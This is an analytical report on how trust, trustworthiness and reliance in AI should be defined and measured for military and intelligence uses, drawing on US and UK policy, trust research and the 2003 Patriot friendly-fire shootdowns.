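# Defining Trust in AI Systems for Particular National Security Uses

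## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean for AI in national security

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, propose targets, guard networks, draft documents and plan operations, and their policies commonly call for AI that people can trust. Trust here is a relation between a trustor, the person or body that trusts, and a trustee, usually the system but sometimes the company that supplies it or the organisation that runs it. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test US military systems, point to more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. In everyday use, the word can refer to what someone thinks of a system, how good the system is, or whether anyone acts on what it produces. These three things need separate names because each can change without the others changing.

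### A state, a property and an act

Trust is a state of the person. Razin and Alexander describe it as an attitude, belief or expectation. In their working definition, the trustor gives the trustee power over some of the trustor's goals, believing that they could not have reached those goals better alone. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military human-machine teams from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust more narrowly as a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do defined tasks. Razin and Alexander's definition also includes a handover of power, which sounds more like an act than a belief. Researchers still dispute whether trust is an attitude, an intention or an act.

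Both definitions do at least treat trust as something the human has. Konaev and colleagues stress this because much defence research is meant to "build trust into the system" through features such as explainability. Engineers can build in those features, but an operator may still not trust the system. Konaev and colleagues found few US military research programmes that directly studied operators' trust.

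Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it deserves to be relied on for a given task under given conditions. Razin and Alexander treat it as varying with the trustor's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order on AI across the American military and intelligence agencies, splits the property into parts. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. By these definitions, a program that finds vehicles in clear summer imagery may be reliable but not robust if it fails on snowy images. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it, and steerability is the ability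 to shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. The memorandum's list of definitions does not include trust.

Reliance means using a system's output or handing it a task. A log can record reliance but cannot directly show whether someone trusts the system, because people sometimes act on output they doubt and ignore output they believe.

A hypothetical case shows how trust, trustworthiness and reliance can occur separately. An AI aid sorts satellite images for an analyst, placing those it scores as most worth viewing at the top of her queue. In her first month she thinks highly of the aid, but it misses many images that matter. Her office has not yet cleared it for live work, so she reviews the images by hand. She trusts an untrustworthy aid but does not rely on it. The developer then releases a much better version, but she has heard about the misses and switches the sorting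 off. The aid is now trustworthy for her task, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. Later her office moves her to a new region, where the aid performs badly. Images arrive faster than she can read them, and her supervisor tells her to work down the aid's list. She does so while expecting it to fail, so she relies on an aid that is untrustworthy in the new region and that she does not trust.

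Research has also documented this kind of grudging reliance. Razin and Alexander cite research in which explanations gave operators so much information that they relied on the system because they had no capacity left to do otherwise. They also cite experiments in which people under stress followed robots they did not trust or think competent. Razin and Alexander call this over-trust, which shows how easily trust and reliance are confused. Someone who follows a robot she distrusts relies on it too much even though her trust in it is low.

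### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Over-reliance means relying on a system when that is not justified, and under-reliance means failing to rely on it when that is justified. Konaev and colleagues write that too little trust in a capable system wastes time and leaves the system idle, while too much trust in a limited or untested one leads people to use it where it will fail. Increasing trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. Razin and Alexander add that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, which is one reason to have someone else measure it.

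Razin and Alexander's main example of over-reliance is the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system with an autonomous mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that the aircraft were not missiles, and stop the engagement or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did neither, which Razin and Alexander attribute to training that had taught them to trust the system when it reported something odd. Testing before the war had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of live passes and hundreds of simulated trajectories. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked.

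Razin and Alexander grant that many factors besides trust contributed to both shootdowns, and that the absence of any one of them would have prevented the deaths. But the Patriot had a good record against missiles, and the confidence it earned there carried over to a different task, telling a missile from a friendly jet, where there was little evidence that it was reliable.

Under-reliance is harder to spot, since nobody investigates help that an operator didn't use. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that users never come to trust a system that performs below a threshold, which is between 70 and 85 per cent depending on the task. A system below that threshold could still be worth using. If an analyst only needs her queue sorted better than by order of arrival, a mediocre sorter may be enough, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

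### Whose trust is at issue

Several parties have to decide something about a system, and their decisions differ:

- An operator, such as a pilot or an analyst, decides whether to act on a particular output.
- A commander decides whether to use the system on a mission, and answers for the result.
- A tester decides which conditions to try, and whether the results bear out what the developer claims.
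- An authorising official decides whether the system may enter service or connect to a network. In the US one form of this permission is an Authorization to Operate.
- A legislature decides what the law allows, what to fund and what to investigate.
- The public decides, through elections and pressure on its representatives, whether to tolerate the use at all.
- An ally decides whether to act on the system's output, or to operate alongside forces that do.

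These parties need different evidence. According to Razin and Alexander, an operator has to understand what the system is for and when to expect it to work, but mostly does not need to know how it works. A developmental tester, who examines the system while engineers are still building it, needs a different level of insight into the algorithm. Members of the public may care most about whether it is fair. A paper from RUSI, a London defence research institute, assumes that the military cannot effectively adopt AI for decision-making unless operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all trust it. This assumption is common, but it is not a finding of the paper.

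Konaev and colleagues warn that joint operations could suffer if commanders from some NATO countries are more reluctant than others to use AI. It is unclear how much countries differ in their trust of AI. In one survey they cite, 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States, but in earlier research on attitudes to robots, the American participants were the most positive.

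The trustee can also be the company that supplies the system. An agency might be satisfied with how a model performs and still distrust its supplier. In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

### The range of uses

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Defense Department's approach to AI. According to the review, the department defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and taking action, whether digitally or as the software behind a physical machine. Officials told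 GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific scenarios in which someone uses AI, as of February 2026. This count does not show how many people use AI in each scenario or what happens when it fails.

Image analysis is one of the older uses. Maven, which the department set up in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The use cases GAO examined also included automatic target recognition, in which software picks out possible targets from sensor data, and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision.

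Chat assistants have spread much more widely. The Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Defense Department, plans to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models through a project named GenAI.mil. Another of its projects is to develop agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Air Force is also buying uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. Some uses are administrative. In Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026), the service's senior enlisted leader said that AI prepares background material for promotion decisions but does not choose the officers.

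How much a trustor can check varies across this range. An analyst who doubts Maven can look at the picture. In Air Force experiments in 2025, which ExecutiveGov also reported, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 proposed solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. No staff could read about a hundred proposals a minute, so a commander who chose from a shortlist would be relying on whatever had produced it. Agents are harder still to check because they act between one human check and the next. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Users' comfort would be justified only if the agents were trustworthy.

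### Current policy in the United States and Britain

The Defense Department calls its approach Responsible AI. GAO describes it as a way of designing, developing, deploying and using AI that puts the department's ethical principles into practice and so makes its systems more trustworthy. The principles date from 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets, and the 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway set out 64 lines of work. The Pathway's reason for the effort is that trust will overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. The definition therefore concerns a property of systems, while the promised benefit is that people will trust those systems and rely on them more. The two fit together only if people's trust is calibrated to how trustworthy the systems are.

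The January 2026 strategy puts much more weight on speed. In the memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called for removing "blockers" in testing, certification and Authorizations to Operate, among other areas, and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also gave Responsible AI a new emphasis, directing the department to use models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A tester could try to measure a model's objectivity, but usage policies are a matter of contract, and the absence of one is no evidence that a model does a task well.

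Two of Hegseth's instructions affect trust. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Evidence that a system is trustworthy applies to a particular version, so each replacement puts some of the old evidence in doubt, and a month is not long to gather more. He also wants decisions about future funding to rest mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage measures how much people rely on a system, and over-reliance would raise it just as justified reliance would. Good measures of mission impact might distinguish the two.

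In NSPM-11, five months later, the White House still called for rigorous testing and evaluation, asked for standard methods within 120 days, and kept commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The department may not have enough staff to do this work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), GAO found that 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026 and that the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

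GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, those on four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common such gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still a concern, because without monitoring nobody can tell whether a system that deserved trust at launch still does.

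Britain's Ministry of Defence prefers the word "dependable". Its main policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive that binds all defence projects containing AI. The ministry aims to "cultivate trust" in AI while reducing the risks of its "use, misuse or disuse", which can include both over-reliance and under-reliance. It wants to reassure its own leadership and staff, Parliament and the public, and it expects responsible processes to give NATO allies more assurance too. The ministry acknowledges that the directive is in many ways something to aim for, because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

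In *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff also promised to deploy AI "rapidly and responsibly". But the directive contains no list of approved systems. The ministry argues that it could not write one because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry also says that no single definition of AI suits all its applications.

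## Why one definition does not fit every setting

The British ministry's remark about defining AI applies equally to trust in AI. People trust a system to do a particular task under particular conditions. An analyst may trust an image sorter to find airfields in a desert but not trucks under trees, so she cannot say whether she trusts it without knowing the task. The official who authorises the software and the legislators who fund it need different evidence from hers. If a definition omits who trusts the system, for which task and under which conditions, testers cannot tell what to test. For example, a contract might require that "users trust the system". One tester could survey experienced analysts who work on desert imagery and report a pass, while another could watch new analysts struggle with forest imagery and report a failure. Both may have tested properly, but the contract does not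 specify which result counts.

This argument rules out definitions that omit those particulars. It does not show that every project must invent its own, and people who want a common vocabulary for military AI have good reasons.

### Tate's case against a single notion of trust

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) argued that speaking of trust in AI as a single thing is not useful, and that design and testing alone cannot "build in" any important kind of trust. He wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

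Tate cites a 2020 paper by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. They wrote that testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to hand it a task, by giving them relevant and easily understood data. Tate treats these as two separate needs. The commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence in the system to authorise its use in specified contexts. The operator needs to rely on it when appropriate and not otherwise, which depends on training, interface design and familiarity as well as on test results. Congress wants a justification for the spending, and the public wants to believe that the system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits.

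Evidence that persuades one of these groups may be of no use to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators, but that the public might well take it into account.

He objects to the idea of "building in" trust because developers, unlike a watchmaker building in accuracy, cannot do it by themselves. They often have to work out with the people concerned, by trial and error, how to use the system and what kind of explanation helps. His best evidence that good software and good test results do not ensure good use comes from medical imaging. In controlled experiments, AI systems that interpret images made doctors better at identifying cancers. In clinical practice, they raised costs without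 improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the difference to a laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

Tate says that some problems of human-machine teamwork need solving at the design stage, because later changes to training or the interface will not generally fix them, but he argues that design alone is not enough. He would also like to replace most talk of trust with talk of assured trustworthiness and appropriate reliance. This works well for an authorising official, who can ask for a stated claim, the evidence for it and a level of confidence, but less well for the operator, whose readiness to rely on the system affects how well the two perform together. Tate cannot leave out the operator's state of mind altogether, because one of his own criteria for a trustworthy system is that the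 people meant to use it will use it correctly.

### How confidence in Patriot outran the evidence

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what can happen when an organisation trusts a system without specifying what it is trusted to do. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which fires only if a person authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, which fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and a machine is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance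 was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and that its complacency led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Patriot's record was mixed even then. Razin and Alexander note that 28 American soldiers died in a barracks in Dhahran when Patriot failed to engage, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

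The tests before the 2003 war missed much of what the war would bring, but they did give warnings. An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), states that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information never reached operator training or tactics. Meanwhile, Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". More testing would therefore have closed only part of the gap, because the Army was not passing on what it had already learned.

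The automatic mode was also poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, it estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even very rare errors could kill someone. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation would have made more sense if coalition forces had faced heavy missile attacks. In a heavy attack, most objects the software labels as missiles are missiles, but when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, the same error rate makes a much larger share of those labels wrong.

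No single figure measures Patriot's reliability for both pilots and operators. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which might matter to a pilot, although not every sortie passed near a Patriot unit. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Two in 11 is the more relevant figure for an operator deciding whether to let a shot go ahead.

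### The two shootings and the share of operator trust

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* says the battery destroyed the aircraft three minutes later, and describes the software's criteria for such missiles as very broad, covering types from around the world. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had failed without anyone noticing. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so a newly trained crew was cut off from other units. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The contributory factors listed by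 the Ministry of Defence included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

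It is hard to say how much of this came from operators trusting the machine too much. Like Razin and Alexander, Hawley blames over-reliance, which he calls a major contributor, but he questions whether people at the time could have been expected to stop the shot at the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. By his account, the director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. That would be a mistake about how the system was set rather than too much trust in its decisions.

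The Defense Science Board put more weight on other causes. Its list of shortfalls began with the electronic identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, followed by the weak links between air defence units. It then turned to Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, and to operators who had learned to trust them. It added that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training that had focused on ballistic missiles and let other skills deteriorate.

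Hawley gives the most detailed account of the human side, though he is not a disinterested witness. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning of the dangers of automatic operation, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. It seems fair to conclude that misplaced trust, much of it the Army's rather than the crews', contributed to both deaths and policy, but that nobody can say how much. A better definition of trust might have led someone to ask what evidence supported using the automatic mode among thousands of friendly aircraft, though it would not have repaired the Tornado's identification equipment.

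The response to the shootings was almost as undiscriminating as the original confidence in Patriot. The Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, even for the task it had done well. No more missiles came, but if they had, the coalition would have suffered from relying on Patriot too little. Hawley concludes that trust in such a system "will always be situation-specific" and that crews have to learn when to trust it and when to check more closely.

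### What is different about national security

Checking whether trust fits a situation is harder in some settings than in others. *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings* (Stracuzzi and Speed, 2020) explains why military and intelligence work is among the hard ones. Stracuzzi and Speed work at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. They use "analytics" to mean any computational method that connects data with decisions.

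One obstacle is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer. If an image sorter puts a picture of a hidden missile launcher at the bottom of the queue and nobody looks at it, the miss may never appear in any statistics. The analyst could keep trusting the sorter for years with no chance of discovering such errors.

Knowing the right answer may not be enough to judge someone's trust. Stracuzzi and Speed give the example of a doctor interpreting a COVID-19 test. If we knew exactly how test results, symptoms and patient history relate to the disease, we could work out the best possible diagnosis from the available information and compare it with the doctor's. If the two differed, she might have misplaced her trust by giving the test too much or too little weight. But she might instead have misjudged the symptoms, reasoned badly from sound information, or seen patients in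 whom the disease behaves differently. An observer generally cannot tell which of these happened without knowing how she weighs the evidence. The same problem arises when an analyst rejects a correct alert.

Mistakes may also do more harm on a mission, where Stracuzzi and Speed say the consequences are often more severe than in a laboratory or a business. A volunteer who trusts a faulty aid in an experiment may lose a few points, but she might not behave the same way if the aid were helping to choose a target.

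An adversary may also try to manipulate the system. Stracuzzi and Speed list detecting manipulation as a research gap, along with the possibility that someone could make a system report more confidence than it should. Inflated confidence is a particular problem for calibrated trust, because an operator who has correctly learned that a score of 95 per cent usually means the system is right will be the easiest to fool once an enemy can raise the score.

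These conditions give reason to doubt that laboratory findings will carry over to the field, although Stracuzzi and Speed were setting a research agenda and did not measure how well the findings transfer. None of the conditions is unique to defence. Doctors face severe consequences and uncertain diagnoses, and banks face adversaries. An intelligence analyst may face them all at once, so a definition of trust for her work needs to state the stakes and the likely adversary as well as the task.

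Stracuzzi and Speed aim for appropriate use and better mission performance, not just calibrated trust, because people may trust an analytic appropriately and still use it badly.

### Trusting the supplier

Trust in the company behind a system requires yet another kind of evidence. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* describes a 2026 showdown between Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could make fatal decisions without human input. Hegseth's January instruction on suppliers' usage policies also raises the question of who decides what a model may do.

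If a company restricts a use of its model because it thinks the model is not reliable enough, tests could help to settle the dispute. They will not help if the company objects to the use however well the model performs. Tests also cannot show whether the company is likely to restrict or withdraw the model later. Evidence on that comes from the contract, the company's past conduct and who controls the software once it is running. A definition of trust that covers only the model's accuracy would leave out both the company's objections to a use and the risk that it later restricts or withdraws the model.

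### How much disagreement there is

Razin and Alexander report more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, in addition to the hundred or more definitions of trust in technology. They say that a dozen academic fields study the subject, each with its own approach. The variety may exist partly because researchers in one field do not read work from the others. Sandia National Laboratories' *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings* (2020), the full report behind the Stracuzzi and Speed presentation, reviewed literature from computer science, statistics, human factors and several branches of psychology and cognitive science. Researchers in these communities tended not to cite one another, and the review found no agreed theory of what influences trust and no established way to study it.

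Some definitions may be rewordings of others, so counting them does not show how far they differ. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) looked at how researchers use "trust" and 12 terms from the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, including reliability, safety, security and explainability. Of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021, about 322,000, or 14 per cent, had at least one of the 13 terms in the title or abstract. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all.

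For most of the terms, researchers' usage mostly agreed with NIST's. Many of the exceptions used a term in the same sense but applied it to a different subject. About a third of the "reliability" papers, for example, were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine, and about half of the "safety" papers were about using AI to make something else safe. In other cases, the meanings did conflict. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word for a technical component of an algorithm, while policymakers usually mean unfair discrimination. Amazon's definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" were nearly the reverse of NIST's.

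This is only modest evidence, because highly cited papers may not be typical and abstracts rarely include definitions. It also concerns words for the properties of systems more than words for what people think of them. Of the 50 papers that used "trust", 40 also used another of the terms, especially privacy, security or explainability. Researchers may agree fairly well on what makes a system reliable and still disagree about what it means for an operator to trust it.

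A more pessimistic view is that the disagreement is too fundamental for better drafting to resolve. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, identifies four worldviews behind the phrase "trustworthy AI", in which trust is something to measure, a matter of agency and social contract, a question of who holds power, or a practical matter of everyday checking. One discussion at one university cannot show how common each view is. But a commander who wants error rates and a citizen who wants to know who is accountable for a strike could read the same test report and reasonably disagree about whether it bears on trust at all. For a single project, they can leave that disagreement unresolved as long as they agree on which questions need answers, and for whom.

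### The case for a shared lexicon

If every project writes its own definition, nobody can compare the results. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and the world. Probasco and colleagues likewise want policymakers and researchers to share terms and interpret them the same way. A shared definition also matters commercially, because a supplier who may choose what "trusted" means can choose something its product already does.

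CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* compares guidance on trustworthy AI from five allies: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain. They share principles but define them differently enough to affect whether their systems and forces can work together. They disagree about who should receive an explanation and what it should explain. All five want a human to answer for harm, but they have not yet defined how to decide which human. Not all of them mention malicious attacks when they discuss security, so one ally could call a system secure without having considered attacks, and another could assume it had.

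The hope for a common definition rests partly on the idea that most existing definitions share a core. Razin and Alexander tie the handover of power in their own definition to vulnerability and uncertainty, since the trustor could lose something and cannot be sure of the outcome. They also see researchers converging on three kinds of expectation: that the trustee is competent, that it will follow norms and laws the trustor accepts, and that it supports the trustor's goal. They do not report how many of the hundred definitions contain this core, so "most" is a guess, though a plausible one, since there would be little need for trust if nothing were at stake or in doubt.

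The core of the definition, vulnerability and uncertainty, fits almost every setting. In 2003, Patriot crews were vulnerable and uncertain both when they faced a missile attack and when they watched friendly aircraft return. A definition with only the core would miss the difference that mattered between those two situations.

A shared definition with particulars for each project to fill in could work better. Everyone would use the same sentence, roughly that this trustor trusts this version of this system to do this task under these conditions, against this adversary and with this much at stake. For Patriot, one entry might have read "automatic mode, against ballistic missiles, in a heavy attack" and another "automatic mode, against ballistic missiles, with 4,000 friendly flights for each missile". Anyone comparing the two could have seen that evidence for the first did not establish the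 second. Tate's argument against a single notion of trust is compatible with this shared form, since he already proposes naming the stakeholder, the claim and the level of confidence.

Such a form would largely meet both demands. Allies could compare their entries line by line and see where one had considered attacks and the other had not. Testers would know what to test. But allies could fill in the same form and still disagree about how many errors are too many, and a hurried office could defeat the purpose by writing "all operational conditions." People also can't list conditions they haven't thought of, though that excuse is weaker for Patriot, whose tests had already revealed the misclassifications. The form also doesn't define "trusts." If the word can refer to what an operator believes, intends or does, two allies could agree on every parameter and still measure different things.

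## Definitions of trust as an attitude, an intention or an act

Much of the disagreement over the word "trusts" is about where trust belongs in the sequence from belief to action. The psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein divided that sequence into four steps, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Researchers have called each of these steps trust. For example, an analyst may believe that her image sorter found most airfields last month, feel positive about the sorter, intend to use it tomorrow, and then use it.

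The choice of which step a tester measures matters mainly when the steps disagree, as in this invented case. The analyst has moved to a new region, and 3,000 images arrive during her shift. Perhaps 60 of them matter, and she has time to open 300. She thinks the aid handles this terrain badly and expects it to place only 15 of the 60 in its top 300. If she opened images in order of arrival, she would expect to find about six. So she works down the aid's list, although if asked, she would say she doesn't trust it.

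### Willingness to be vulnerable

One of the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often comes from management research on trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor must expect the other party to do something that matters to her, and must be willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control them.

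This willingness is separate from the risky act. A supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account already trusts him, but she takes no risk until she hands it over. According to Mayer and colleagues, she will hand over the account if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, where that risk excludes her opinion of the employee.

By this definition, the analyst doesn't trust the aid, because she doesn't expect it to find most of what matters, even though she exposes herself to its mistakes. Mayer and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust. Their explanation fits her less well, because the people in their main examples have little to lose, for instance because a powerful manager would punish a colleague who harmed them, while the analyst could miss a missile launcher.

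A tester would have to measure what the trustor is willing to do separately from what she does. Mayer and colleagues consider this willingness the hardest part of their model to measure and suggest using a survey. They would measure risk-taking by observing behaviour, and would count close monitoring of the trustee as a sign that the trustor is not taking the risk. They add that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" must also specify "to do what?"

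The definition is awkward to apply to AI because it requires the trustor to perceive the other party as acting with volition. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but Mayer and colleagues say that he doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. An image sorter may be more like the weather than like a colleague in this respect. But because the condition depends on the trustor's perception, a chat assistant could meet it for one user, who thinks it has a will of its own, but not for another.

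### An attitude towards the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, and the definition does not require the trustor to be willing to do anything.

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because many other things also affect intentions and behaviour, including workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it. Workload can also make an analyst use an aid she thinks is poor. A tester who equated use with trust would underestimate the operator's trust and overestimate the analyst's.

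The analyst has little trust in the aid by Lee and See's definition, because she expects it to miss 45 of the 60 images. The word "help" leaves some room for doubt, because she also expects to find nine more images with the aid than without it. She might answer no to "Will the aid find the images that matter?" and yes to "Will it help you find more of them?" A tester who uses this definition therefore has to state the goal precisely.

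Testers can ask about trust as an attitude before anyone has used the system, because an attitude requires no action. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) adopted Lee and See's definition for this reason. Its 320 participants rated ways of using AI to plan meals or set prison sentences after only reading about them. But they had nothing to lose, and vulnerability is part of the definition. An analyst who has only read about a sorter may rate it more generously than she would while using it during a busy shift.

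Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to describe how closely an attitude of trust follows a system. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent aid only slightly more than a bad one. If an operator's trust has high functional specificity, she judges each function or mode separately. If it has high temporal specificity, it follows short-term changes in performance. In these terms, the Army's blanket trust in Patriot before 2003 lacked functional specificity.

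### Reliance counted as trust

Some researchers define trust as the act of relying on something, or as the vulnerable position that results. According to the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a report on teams of people and AI, many studies of system performance define or measure trust as reliance on a system or compliance with it.

If trust is defined as an act, the analyst trusts the aid, because the log shows that she opened the top 300 images and none of the others. Logs are easy to collect, don't interrupt anyone's work and record the behaviour that affects the mission. But they don't record her reasons. She could have produced the same log because she admired the aid, was following orders or didn't know how to switch off the sorting.

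*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 1,156 articles, distinguishes trust from reliance and calls cases like the analyst's "reliance without trust." Readers can't always tell from a study's stated definition which of the two the researchers measured. Benk and colleagues cite an earlier review of 83 articles on AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers borrowed definitions from the social sciences without properly building them into their experiments.

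Combining attitude and intention in one definition still leaves trust hard to measure. Ashoori and Weisz quote a definition by Madsen and Gregor, in which trust in a decision aid is the extent to which a user is confident in its advice and willing to act on it. If an analyst is willing to act on the advice but not confident in it, it is unclear how a tester should turn that into a single score.

### Power over the trustor's goals

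In Razin and Alexander's definition of trust, the trustee has power over some of the trustor's goals. A tester can check two requirements, that the trustor handed over this power herself and that she believes she could not have done better on her own.

The analyst appears to meet both conditions. She let the aid decide which images she would see, and she believes she would find fewer without it. By this definition she trusts an aid that she says she doesn't trust. This is odd because Razin and Alexander elsewhere describe overloaded operators as relying on a system more because they can't handle the work than because they trust it. Reading "on her own" to mean "with enough time" would avoid the contradiction, but they do not include that qualification. If her supervisor had ordered her to follow the list, she might not count as trusting the aid, since she would not have chosen to hand over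 the power.

The comparison with working alone is still useful for decisions about delegation, and a tester can check the analyst's belief by having a colleague review the same images without the aid. The comparison is much less informative when people can't do the task unaided. Patriot crews could not intercept ballistic missiles by hand, so almost any crew that chose automatic mode would count as trusting it, however bad they thought it was.

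### Capability, integrity and benevolence

Researchers who disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or an act often agree on what it is based on. Mayer and colleagues list the trustor's perceptions of the trustee's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See relate these to a machine's performance, process and purpose. Razin and Alexander describe three kinds of expectation, which they call capability-based, structural and affective trust. The three accounts are similar, but their differences matter for software.

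Capability, the ability to do the task, is the easiest of the three to apply. Mayer and colleagues stress that it is specific to the task and the situation. Testers can measure it separately for each task.

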